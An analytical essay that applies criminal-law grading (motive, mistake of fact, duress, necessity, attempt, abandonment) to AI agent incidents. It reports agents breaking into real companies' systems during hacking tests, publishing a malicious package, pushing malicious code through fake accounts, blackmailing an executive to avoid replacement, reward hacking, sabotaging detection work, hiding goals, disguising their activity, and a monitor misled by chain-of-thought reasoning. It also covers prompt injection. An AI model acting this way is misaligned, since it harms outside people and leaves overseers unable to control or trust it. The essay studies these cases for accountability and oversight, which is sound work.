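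Segev replies that a legal system should be judged as a whole, including its defenses, its sentences and the decisions of prosecutors. The officer was convicted of murder and is likely to serve much longer than Kevorkian did. Segev concludes that criminal law already gives motive considerable weight, and may give it too much. The reply is less convincing where a sentence is mandatory. An English judge can shorten the minimum term for a mercy killer but must still impose a life sentence.

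### Four reasons to delete a folder

The same two stages would work for an AI agent. Investigators would first grade the incident by what the agent intended and knew, and then use its motive to decide what to do with the agent. Suppose an agent knows a folder holds the only copy of a client's records and deletes the folder to destroy the records. The grade is purpose in every row of the table, but the motive differs.

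| Why the agent wants the records gone | What should stop it | Where to expect more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience: the user ordered it to destroy them | Withdrawing the order | Wherever someone gives it a harmful order |
| Score-seeking: an automatic grader awards points for each record removed | Removing the points | Wherever damage or cheating earns points |
| Self-protection: the records show its past mistakes, and staff may replace it if they read them | Letting it learn that staff have already read them | During audits, monitoring and replacement |
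| Spite: it wants this client to suffer | Giving it a different client's folder | In any other work for this client |

An investigator can test these explanations by making the changes in the second column one at a time and running the agent again. This is easier than establishing a person's motive, since nobody can rerun a crime. The agent may still have more than one motive, so the investigator would also have to make some of the changes together.

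The most innocent-sounding motive is not necessarily the safest. An obedient agent may do no harm for years under a careful owner, then destroy anything a thief tells it to. The score-seeker might need only a better grader, but letting the self-protecting agent manage its own logs would be risky.

Hall's definition of motive doesn't transfer well to these agents because it refers to an effect, with an accompanying emotion, that a person wants to produce in himself. Williams's chain of reasons doesn't require emotion, so a functional state can link deleting the folder to removing the records, and removing the records to earning points.

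Keeping the two stages apart makes sense for machines too. Two engineers can agree that an agent destroyed the records deliberately but disagree about why. If developers punished an agent less whenever its chain of thought included a well-meaning reason, training could teach it to write such reasons. This is Segev's concern about concealment, and it may be more serious for a system that developers repeatedly adjust to improve its scores.

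### What models learn from the reason for an act

Training experiments suggest that the reason attached to an act can affect a language model's later behavior in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

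In a control experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. The model trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers, so the flaws in the code alone cannot explain the difference.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues also found the broader effect with different models and data. They trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a very small model with half a billion parameters.

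Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied a model that learned reward hacking, which means earning points without doing the task. For instance, a model can make a program exit early so that it seems to have passed its tests. The researchers gave the model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by trial and error on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses.

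The researchers then used a technique called inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but the other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. As in Betley's control experiment, the acts in training stayed much the same while the text explaining them changed.

Betley's team put the teaching purpose in the user's request, and no one showed that the model adopted it as its own reason. The results therefore don't establish that the first models learned a bad motive and the others a good one. Another explanation is that a model trained to write insecure code on request learns to do so only when asked, so its behavior elsewhere hardly changes. Such conditional learning is possible. When Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, it gave misaligned answers almost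 exclusively when the phrase was present.

Another result makes good motives a less likely explanation. Daniel Tan and colleagues, in another 2025 paper on inoculation prompting, trained a model on the insecure code under an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. When they later removed the instruction, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained without it, even though the instruction gave it a bad motive. Both this prompt and the one about teaching a class make the insecure code less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves without them.

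Even the models that misbehaved may not have had a motive. A model that praises AI tyranny in one answer and gives harmful medical advice in another may be imitating a kind of character from its training data, without pursuing any goal across the two conversations. In Betley's main experiment, the model also answered normally about 80 percent of the time. Evidence of a motive would have to be more like that in the table above, where an agent changes its methods as circumstances change but keeps working toward the same further result.

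The experiments give engineers a reason to keep the original request when they train a model on records of an agent's past work. Suppose a client asks an agent to destroy old files and the agent does so. If the engineers train another model on the deletion but leave out the request, they may teach it that agents destroy people's files unasked.

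## Mistake of fact, duress and necessity

A good motive rarely saves a defendant from conviction, but courts do acquit people who misunderstood the facts, gave in to a threat or broke the law to prevent something worse. A woman who takes a stranger's umbrella because she thinks it is her own is not a thief, since the prosecution cannot prove the mens rea of theft, which includes an intention to take someone else's property. Duress and necessity are different because the defendant knew what he was doing. A hostage who drives a getaway car with a gun to his head did something wrong but has an excuse, so he is not to blame. If a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard, he has a justification, which means he was right to break in.

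### Must a mistake be reasonable?

Under section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code, a mistake of fact is a defense if it rules out the state of mind that the offense requires. By this standard, an AI agent that deletes a client's records because it sincerely believes a backup exists does not knowingly destroy them, but only a reasonable mistake would also clear it of negligence.

If a defendant would have been guilty of a lesser offense had he been right about the facts, the Code lowers the grade of his offense to that of the lesser one. A man who breaks into a house at night thinking it is a shop is still guilty of burglary, but at the grade for burglary of a shop.

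In *DPP v Morgan* (1975), English judges had to decide whether a mistaken belief in consent must be reasonable to be a defense to rape. An air force officer invited three other servicemen to have sex with his wife and, they claimed, told them that any resistance would be a pretense. She resisted, and they raped her. The trial judge told the jurors that believing she consented was a defense only if the belief was reasonable. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that an honest belief was enough, because a man who believes that a woman consents does not intend to have sex with her without consent. The Lords still upheld the convictions, since no reasonable jury would have believed the men's story. Parliament later required a reasonable belief in rape cases, but English courts still judge a person who claims self-defense on the facts as he honestly believed them.

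The majority's argument is hard to fault as an interpretation of "intend". The argument for requiring a reasonable belief is based on fairness to the victim, who suffers the harm if the defendant is wrong, even though he could have avoided the mistake simply by asking.

### Six test runs on the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes AI agents that were mistaken about whether their surroundings were real. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

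The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told them that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. Axios later corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that the models had not "escaped", because the connection was already open.

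Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. It could not reach its fictional target, so it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. In all four runs it recognized that the company was real, but this never made it stop. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer data, and in one run it apparently deleted a user's account.

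Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one before it found a free email service. The package stayed online for about an hour, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database.

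The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost its target partway through the exercise. It tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that the network was a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. Later it recognized that the company was real, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. In September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it instead concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

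### Grading the three models

All three models broke in on purpose. Their mistakes were about the circumstances, namely whether the systems belonged to outsiders and whether the owners had agreed to an attack.

Opus 4.7's defense resembles the one in *Morgan*, because the model knew that the company was real but believed it had permission to enter. When researchers interrupted copies of the run, the model said in 89 percent of cases that the company was real and in 75 percent that it was authorized to enter. When asked who had authorized it, the model always conceded that it had no permission. The belief still seems to have influenced what the model did. When researchers added a banner forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model took any action against the company fell from about 69 to 23 percent. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

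The belief was therefore probably honest, but it was not reasonable. Opus 4.7 had inferred permission from a similar name and from being able to reach the site. Under the *Morgan* rule, it would not be guilty of an offense that required knowing that the owner had not consented, but it would at least be negligent. It may also have been reckless, because in the follow-up answers it gave an average probability of 25 percent that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. However, the question may have created a doubt that the model did not have during the attack.

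Mythos 5's belief is harder to accept. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that the internet was simulated. One sign that is ten times as likely on the real internet raises the chance that it is real from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Three independent signs of that strength multiply the odds by 1,000:

(1/99) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10 to 1

The internet is then about 91 percent likely to be real. But an agent that explains away each sign as it appears, then returns to its original odds, never gets above 9 percent. Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned somewhat like this. When researchers showed the results of its commands to fresh copies one at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. The original had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1 percent of its actions. In the model's partial defense, the signs were not fully independent, since a sufficiently elaborate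 replica would produce all of them together. Anthropic also suspects that models trained largely in simulated environments may lean toward concluding that they are in one. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

Mythos 5's reasoning about a real attack shows that it had noticed the risk before anyone asked about it. When the researchers added signs of a real system just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. It still continued at about the same rate as before, roughly 45 percent. When a line in the output stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by that route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 went ahead when it thought harm was possible and mostly stopped when harm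 was certain, so recklessness is the best-fitting grade.

The timing complicates this grade, because a court ordinarily requires the guilty mind and the prohibited act to occur at the same time. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. A grader who looked only at the moment of publication might find an honest mistake. It makes more sense to treat the whole plan as one course of conduct, as courts sometimes do, because otherwise an agent could lower its grade by convincing itself that a danger it had already recognized wasn't real.

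The internal model took more care, spending about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the question, but its reading of the evidence was still biased. It took 31 percent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy took 66 percent of the same observations that way. It considered the risk and wrongly dismissed it, so it was probably negligent, or reckless if it still had some doubt. It believed that the machines it attacked were set up for other competitors in the exercise. If the exercise had forbidden attacks on those machines, the Code's rule about lesser offenses would suggest grading it as a player who had broken the rules of a game.

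| Model | Before signs of a real target | When the signs appeared | After accepting that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | No fault | Soon accepted that the company was real | Continued; negligent or reckless about permission |
| Mythos 5 | No fault | Reckless about harming outsiders | Never firmly accepted it |
| Internal model | No fault | Negligent, or reckless if it still had doubts | Stopped |

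Stopping does not undo the break-in, and it may not show a reliable habit. When researchers replayed up to ten actions from the moment of recognition, the internal model backed away in only 5.5 percent of runs. Criminal law has rules for people who abandon a crime partway through, but they apply mainly to crimes not completed.

### Disputes about the evidence

Anthropic warns that changes in wording affected the models' answers, that its edited replays did not perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and that other language models did most of the scoring. It also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. That belief was correct in the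 simulation, so the experiment can't show how often the models would wrongly hold it on the real internet.

A second incident gives Mythos 5 less of an excuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed internet access during a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to persuade the owner to accept it. When the institute's researchers explicitly told the model that the owner was a real person, it attacked at least as often. If it believed them, it had no mistake of fact to excuse it, and the right grade would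 be knowledge.

Outside commentators disagree about how much to infer from these cases. Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, a short blog post on Anthropic's disclosure, remarked that such incidents were becoming a pattern. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two companies' disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. A more basic problem is that Anthropic was judging its own product and changed its assessment within six weeks.

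METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave, according to The Decoder. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the first three incidents and a fourth that Anthropic found in August. The agreement covers transcripts and employee interviews and runs for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in research in November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report was separate from METR's investigation of the break-ins.

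The incidents also show a practical problem with accepting every sincere mistake. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 50 percent of the model's actions without access to the chain of thought, but only about 1 percent with access, because the chain of thought explained that everything was simulated. An honest-belief rule would be safer if graders compared the stated belief with the evidence the agent had seen and with how the agent behaved when that evidence changed.

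### Duress and threatened replacement

Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code allows a defense of duress for a person who commits a crime because someone used or threatened unlawful force against him or another person, if "a person of reasonable firmness" in his situation would have been unable to resist. The defense is not available to someone who recklessly put himself in a position where threats were likely, such as by joining a violent gang. Unlike English law, the Code allows the defense even for murder.

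*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, tested how language models respond to something resembling a threat. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over the model's goals, none of the models blackmailed him.

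A court would not accept duress here. A company may lawfully replace its software, and nobody threatened to shut the model down unless it committed blackmail. An employee who blackmails his manager to avoid losing his job has no duress defense either.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being evaluated. Mythos 5, by contrast, treated its belief that its surroundings were simulated as a reason to go ahead. One possible explanation is that a model that suspects a test of its character has a reason to behave well, while a simulated hacking exercise makes the attack seem permitted. The researchers sorted the Opus 4 runs by what the model wrote and did not assign its belief at random, so the runs in which it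 suspected a test might have differed in other ways too.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had left the models few good options and had placed the affair and the shutdown conspicuously close together, so a model might have treated blackmail as the expected next step in a story. They knew of no such behavior in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticized research on AI scheming more generally for relying on anecdotes, using weak controls and describing models too readily in human terms. The blackmail study did have a control condition, which supports the claim that the threat or the conflict over goals mattered. The study is much weaker evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone outside such a story, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

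### What counts as a threat to a machine?

A threat can change an agent's choice even if the agent cannot suffer. Suppose an agent values completing its goal at 10 and committing blackmail at −8, and being replaced would leave the goal incomplete. Using blackmail to avoid replacement is then worth 2 and accepting replacement is worth 0, so the agent chooses blackmail. Without the threat, the agent can complete the goal anyway and has no reason to blackmail anyone.

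The arithmetic could be the same for a frightened person, but courts excuse him because it would be unfair to demand that he accept death or serious injury when most people would give in too. If a system has no welfare of its own, demanding that it refuse is not unfair to anyone. An engineer should still record the threat, because it explains why the agent acted and when it might do so again, but the threat does not lower the grade. If there were good evidence that a system could suffer, this argument would have to change.

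The requirement of reasonable firmness is also hard to apply to machines. People have limited control over how brave they are, but developers can train a model to resist pressure. If similar models accept being replaced without resorting to blackmail, a grader could reasonably expect the same of this one.

An agent could have a better defense when the threat is to someone else. The Code's duress rule covers threats against another person, so if a criminal threatens to hurt the user unless the agent deletes the records, the defense doesn't require the agent to have any welfare of its own. But an agent that deletes the records to protect the user may well have done the right thing, in which case it needs a justification rather than an excuse.

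### Manipulated agents

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The administrator has approved deletion of this folder", and the agent deletes it. This is much closer to deception than to coercion. Like Opus 4.7, the agent was mistaken about permission, but here somebody caused the mistake deliberately. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who tricks an innocent person into carrying out a crime is guilty as if he had committed it himself.

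Which defence a prompt injection resembles depends on its wording. A false statement that a backup exists misleads the agent about the result of deletion. A threat to have the agent replaced unless it deletes the folder is more like coercion, with the limits already described. Some injections may do neither and only trigger a habit of obeying anything phrased as an instruction. The nearest comparison in criminal law might be involuntary conduct under hypnosis, though an agent that plans several careful steps to carry out the attacker's request behaves more like an employee who follows the latest instruction regardless of who gave it.

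An investigator can test whether the agent was deceived by running it again with a reliable label stating that the sentence came from a stranger. If the agent then leaves the folder alone, its mistake about the source explains the original deletion. Whether that mistake was reasonable depends on how convincing the attack was and what warnings the agent had. If the agent believes the label and still deletes the folder, deception doesn't explain the deletion.

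### Could an agent plead necessity?

In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, leaving its crew of four in an open boat. After almost three weeks, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was already ill, and the three survivors ate him. A ship rescued them four days later. In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the court rejected necessity as a defense to murder. Lord Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and pointed out that the men had chosen the weakest and youngest to die. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

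Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code is more generous. It justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the law they break is meant to prevent. Legislators can exclude the defense for a particular situation. A person who recklessly caused the emergency or recklessly misjudged the need to act also cannot use the defense against a charge for which recklessness is enough, and a person who did either negligently cannot use it against a charge for which negligence is enough.

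None of the break-ins comes close to meeting this test, since failing to find a flag is not a harm that could outweigh an attack on an outsider. A better case would be one where a faulty program is erasing the client's records, nobody is answering messages, and the agent can stop the program only by using an administrator's password without permission. If the agent uses the password and saves the records, it seems wrong to grade it like an agent that used the password to finish a routine job faster.

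Giving agents a general permission to act on necessity is riskier. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 tasks involve a real emergency. An agent recognizes 95 of them, but also wrongly sees an emergency in 1 percent of the other 99,900 tasks, which is 999 false alarms. Only about 9 percent of its unauthorized acts would then be justified. If each justified act saves $10,000 and each false alarm costs $2,000, the permission saves $950,000 and costs $1,998,000. If each justified act saved $50,000 instead, the permission would be worth having. But attackers who knew about the permission could stage emergencies, and Mythos 5's reasoning suggests that an agent may also find reasons to believe there is an emergency when that helps it finish a task.

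It therefore seems better to let the person who grades the agent afterwards decide whether the necessity defense applies than to train agents to decide this for themselves. Before acting, an agent can raise the alarm, pause its own work or take a permitted step that is easy to reverse. An English hospital did something similar in 2000 when it asked a court before separating conjoined twins, an operation that would save one and kill the other. The judges allowed it. A developer can also exclude the defense in advance with a clear prohibition, as a legislature can. Clear rules seem to help. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that explicitly stating the limits of a test environment reduced the models' attempts to exceed them.

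An agent also needs a way to give up. In the fourth break-in, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command did not work, and it went on to break into an outsider's system. It could have done nothing until its budget ran out, so this was not a case of necessity. But when Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working command to end the task and a promise of no penalty, that model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

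## Attempts and preparation

Criminal law also punishes people who try to commit a crime and fail. A man who shoots at his enemy and misses has hurt nobody, but he made the same choice as a murderer, and he may try again. If attempts were legal, the police would have to wait for him to succeed before they could arrest him. But wanting an enemy dead is not a crime, because many people have such thoughts and never act on them. Courts therefore have to decide where preparation ends and an attempt begins.

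Most of the misconduct that researchers have recorded in AI agents did no harm either, because it happened in tests built to prevent any.

### Where an attempt begins

Older tests for attempt measure how close the defendant came to completing the crime. The English judges in *R v Eagleton* (1855) asked whether the defendant had done the last act that depended on him. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man they expected to be carrying a company's payroll. The police arrested them before they found him. The state's highest court reversed Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men had not come dangerously near to robbing anyone.

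English courts now ask whether the defendant's act was "more than merely preparatory", which can still be hard to prove. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from the door of a post office. He had an imitation gun and a threatening note, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in.

Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code requires only a "substantial step" toward the crime, one that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Its examples include lying in wait and scouting the planned scene of the crime. Unlike the proximity tests, which depend on how much the defendant still had to do, this test depends on what he has already done. An American jury could therefore convict someone like Campbell. The obvious objection is that the rule also catches people who would have changed their minds before committing the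 crime.

The table shows how far the destructive folder agent must go before each test counts its conduct as an attempt.

| What the agent has done | Proximity tests | Substantial-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Considered deleting the folder | No act | No act |
| Listed the files in the folder | Preparation | Preparation, since any cleanup starts this way |
| Written the delete command in a script, but not run it | Probably preparation | Attempt, if other evidence makes the purpose clear |
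| Run the command, which a permission setting blocked | Attempt | Attempt |

If the agent had first switched off the backup program, that would probably be a substantial step, because an agent that only meant to clean up would have no reason to do so.

One reason to draw the line between preparation and attempt early is that police need grounds to step in. A monitoring program can block an agent's command without proof of the agent's purpose, so developers can stop what might follow without calling a file listing an attempt. Whoever grades the agent afterwards can wait for stronger evidence.

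### Attempts need a purpose

An attempt usually requires a higher grade of guilt than the completed crime. In England, someone who means only to injure his victim seriously is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but not of attempted murder if the victim survives. The Code also covers a person who believes his act will cause the result, so the aircraft bomber has attempted to murder the passengers even if his bomb is a dud. Recklessness about the result is not enough. A driver who races past a school and hits nobody has not attempted manslaughter, though the Code has a separate offense of recklessly endangering people.

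The rule for circumstances is less strict. If recklessness about whether the victim is a police officer is enough for the completed offense of injuring an officer, it is also enough for the attempt. A man who swings at an officer and misses could be guilty of the attempt even if he only suspected that his opponent was an officer.

If a second copy turns up, an agent that recklessly deleted the folder has therefore neither caused nor attempted harm. A company that records only harm and attempted harm would miss this case, even though the next folder might have no second copy. The company needs a separate category for reckless near misses.

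### Shivpuri's suitcase

In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), a man caught with a suitcase admitted dealing in smuggled drugs, which he thought were heroin or cannabis. Tests showed that the packages contained snuff or a similar harmless plant material. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for an attempted drug offense. A year earlier, in *Anderton v Ryan*, the Lords had acquitted a woman who bought a video recorder in the mistaken belief that it was stolen. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority in that case, admitted in *Shivpuri* that the decision was wrong. The Model Penal Code also judges attempts on the facts as the person believed them to be.

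The argument for convicting Shivpuri is that he would have done exactly the same with real heroin. The objection is that his guilt depended almost entirely on what he said he believed. Buying a cheap video recorder, for example, looks innocent until the buyer confesses to believing it was stolen, and a false confession would be hard to detect.

An AI agent's simulated attack is like Shivpuri's offense if the agent believes its target is a real outsider. If the agent knows the target is simulated, it is more like an actor who stabs a colleague with a stage knife. Many agents seem unsure whether the target is real. If recklessness on that point is enough for the completed offense, an agent that thinks the target may well be real and attacks anyway has committed an attempt, even in a simulation.

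### The rejected code

The *Incident Report* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 describes an attempt on real people. AISI had run a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

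In the worst run, Mythos 5 used malicious code and fake accounts to attack a public software project. The attack failed because a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to the project, rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

Getting the code accepted was a means to finishing the exercise, so the agent did it on purpose. The agent's beliefs about the maintainer are less clear. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* includes an excerpt of reasoning in which the agent accepts that the software platform GitHub is probably real, but the agent seems to have decided that the developers on it were part of the exercise.

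Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that belief by replaying the run in a simulation. When a long-running agent's full record becomes too long, the agent receives a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even after sixteen, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

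A direct question can draw attention to a risk, so these answers don't prove that the model attacked knowingly. It explicitly considered real-world harm in only some of the runs in which it attacked. But it had noticed signs that real people were involved, which is enough for an attempt if the offense requires only recklessness about the target.

### Should failure lower the grade?

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code gives most attempts the same grade as the completed crime, but gives attempts at the most serious felonies a lower grade. Attempted murder therefore carries an ordinary term of at most ten years, while murder can carry life. California generally halves the prison term for an attempt. In England the maximum sentence is the same for an attempt and the completed crime, but judges usually impose a lighter one for the attempt.

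Critics object that punishing failed attempts less than completed crimes rewards luck. Two people might fire at their enemies with equal care, yet one gets a lighter sentence because a gust of wind saved the target. The philosopher David Lewis compared this practice to a lottery in which each would-be killer runs the same risk of the heavier sentence, and thought such a lottery might be fair. Antony Duff instead defends the difference by arguing that the response to a crime should acknowledge whether someone died.

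Duff's reason has little force when the question is what an agent is disposed to do. Mythos 5 would have acted the same up to that point if the maintainer had been careless, so its grade should not depend on his alertness. The damage matters for repairs and compensation, and a company can record it separately. AISI noted that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The Code allows a court to reduce the grade of an attempt that was so unlikely to succeed that neither the act nor the person is dangerous. Applying this rule to AI agents would be risky, because an attack that fails for lack of skill may work when a more capable version of the model tries it.

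### An attack in a simulation

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models in scenarios based on the July incident, in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. In each of the 100 scenarios they generated, an agent faced a difficult hacking exercise, its earlier efforts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet on by accident. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with the filters off, as they had been in July. Another language model simulated the result of every command, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system.

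Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did, but the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. These figures include runs in which the simulated maintainer blocked the code, so even within the simulation, many of the attacks would count only as attempts.

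Souly and colleagues divided the attacks into five stages. In the first two, the agent studied a maintainer and developed malicious code on its own machine, which had no effect outside the exercise. It then created a false identity, tried to influence a reviewer and delivered the code. Under the Model Penal Code, studying a maintainer in order to attack his project could already be the substantial step that an attempt requires. An English court might not find an attempt until the agent approached him. Many runs ended while the agent was still struggling to open an account, so the share that counts as attempts depends on the legal test. The researchers expect that longer runs would have produced more deliveries.

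They also think awareness of the simulation may have caused some of the behavior. Astra sometimes wrote that a maintainer was a real person or that it should treat the effects as real, but it also noticed errors in the simulation. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, an agent believes the target is real in 40 and attacks in 4 of those. It believes the target is simulated in the other 60 and attacks in 25 of those. The overall attack rate is 29 percent, but only the 4 attacks on targets the agent believed were real resemble Shivpuri's offense, and the attack rate when it believes someone could get hurt is 10 percent.

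Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misconduct in simulations as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real, because some models also say this during ordinary use. That makes sense for predicting harm, but for grading, an agent that correctly believes it is in a simulation hasn't attempted to hurt anyone, though its readiness to believe this could make it reckless outside simulations. More realistic tests would reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports simulated runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

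### Changing one's mind

Once an attempt has begun, an English defendant cannot escape conviction by giving up, though he may get a lighter sentence. The Model Penal Code has a defense for a person who abandons the crime completely and voluntarily. The defense gives him a reason to stop, and stopping suggests that his purpose was never very firm. It fails if he stops because the crime has become harder or he is more likely to be caught. It also fails if he is only waiting for a better moment or has switched to a similar victim.

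These exceptions fit several of the agents. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in July, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity instead of giving up. Some of the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested stopped planning an attack on one target after reasoning about harm, then attacked the maintainer. In the Astra study, an agent stopped because it could not open an account, which is not abandonment either. Anthropic's internal model has a better claim to abandonment because it stopped by itself, but it had already completed a break-in.

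To test whether an agent stopped voluntarily, an investigator can remove the obstacle and see whether the agent continues. If an agent halts at a locked folder but deletes the folder as soon as it is unlocked, the lock was all that had stopped the agent.

### Thoughts that lead to nothing

Agents often consider a harmful step in their chain of thought and reject it. Suppose an agent writes, "I could delete this folder, but it may be the only copy, so I'll ask." This is not an attempt, because the agent considered deleting the folder but did not act. The agent had to think about the harm to avoid it. A grader who counted that thought against the agent would rate it below a less careful one that never noticed the danger.

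A more troubling case is an agent that reasons, "I could delete this folder to hurt the client, but staff are watching." An engineer should want to know about that sentence, since the agent might act differently if it thought nobody was watching. The sentence is a reason to test the agent, but not to grade it for misconduct. If the agent saves a plan in a file for a later run, however, saving it is an act and could be a substantial step.

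Graders also have a practical reason not to punish the reasoning itself. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and keep cheating.

However, an agent may reason about limits and still cross them. Astra sometimes wrote that a target was out of scope and then attacked it. It argued, for example, that the attack would be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route was left. A grader should treat these runs as attempts, because the agent acted on the plan it had questioned.

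### Entrapment

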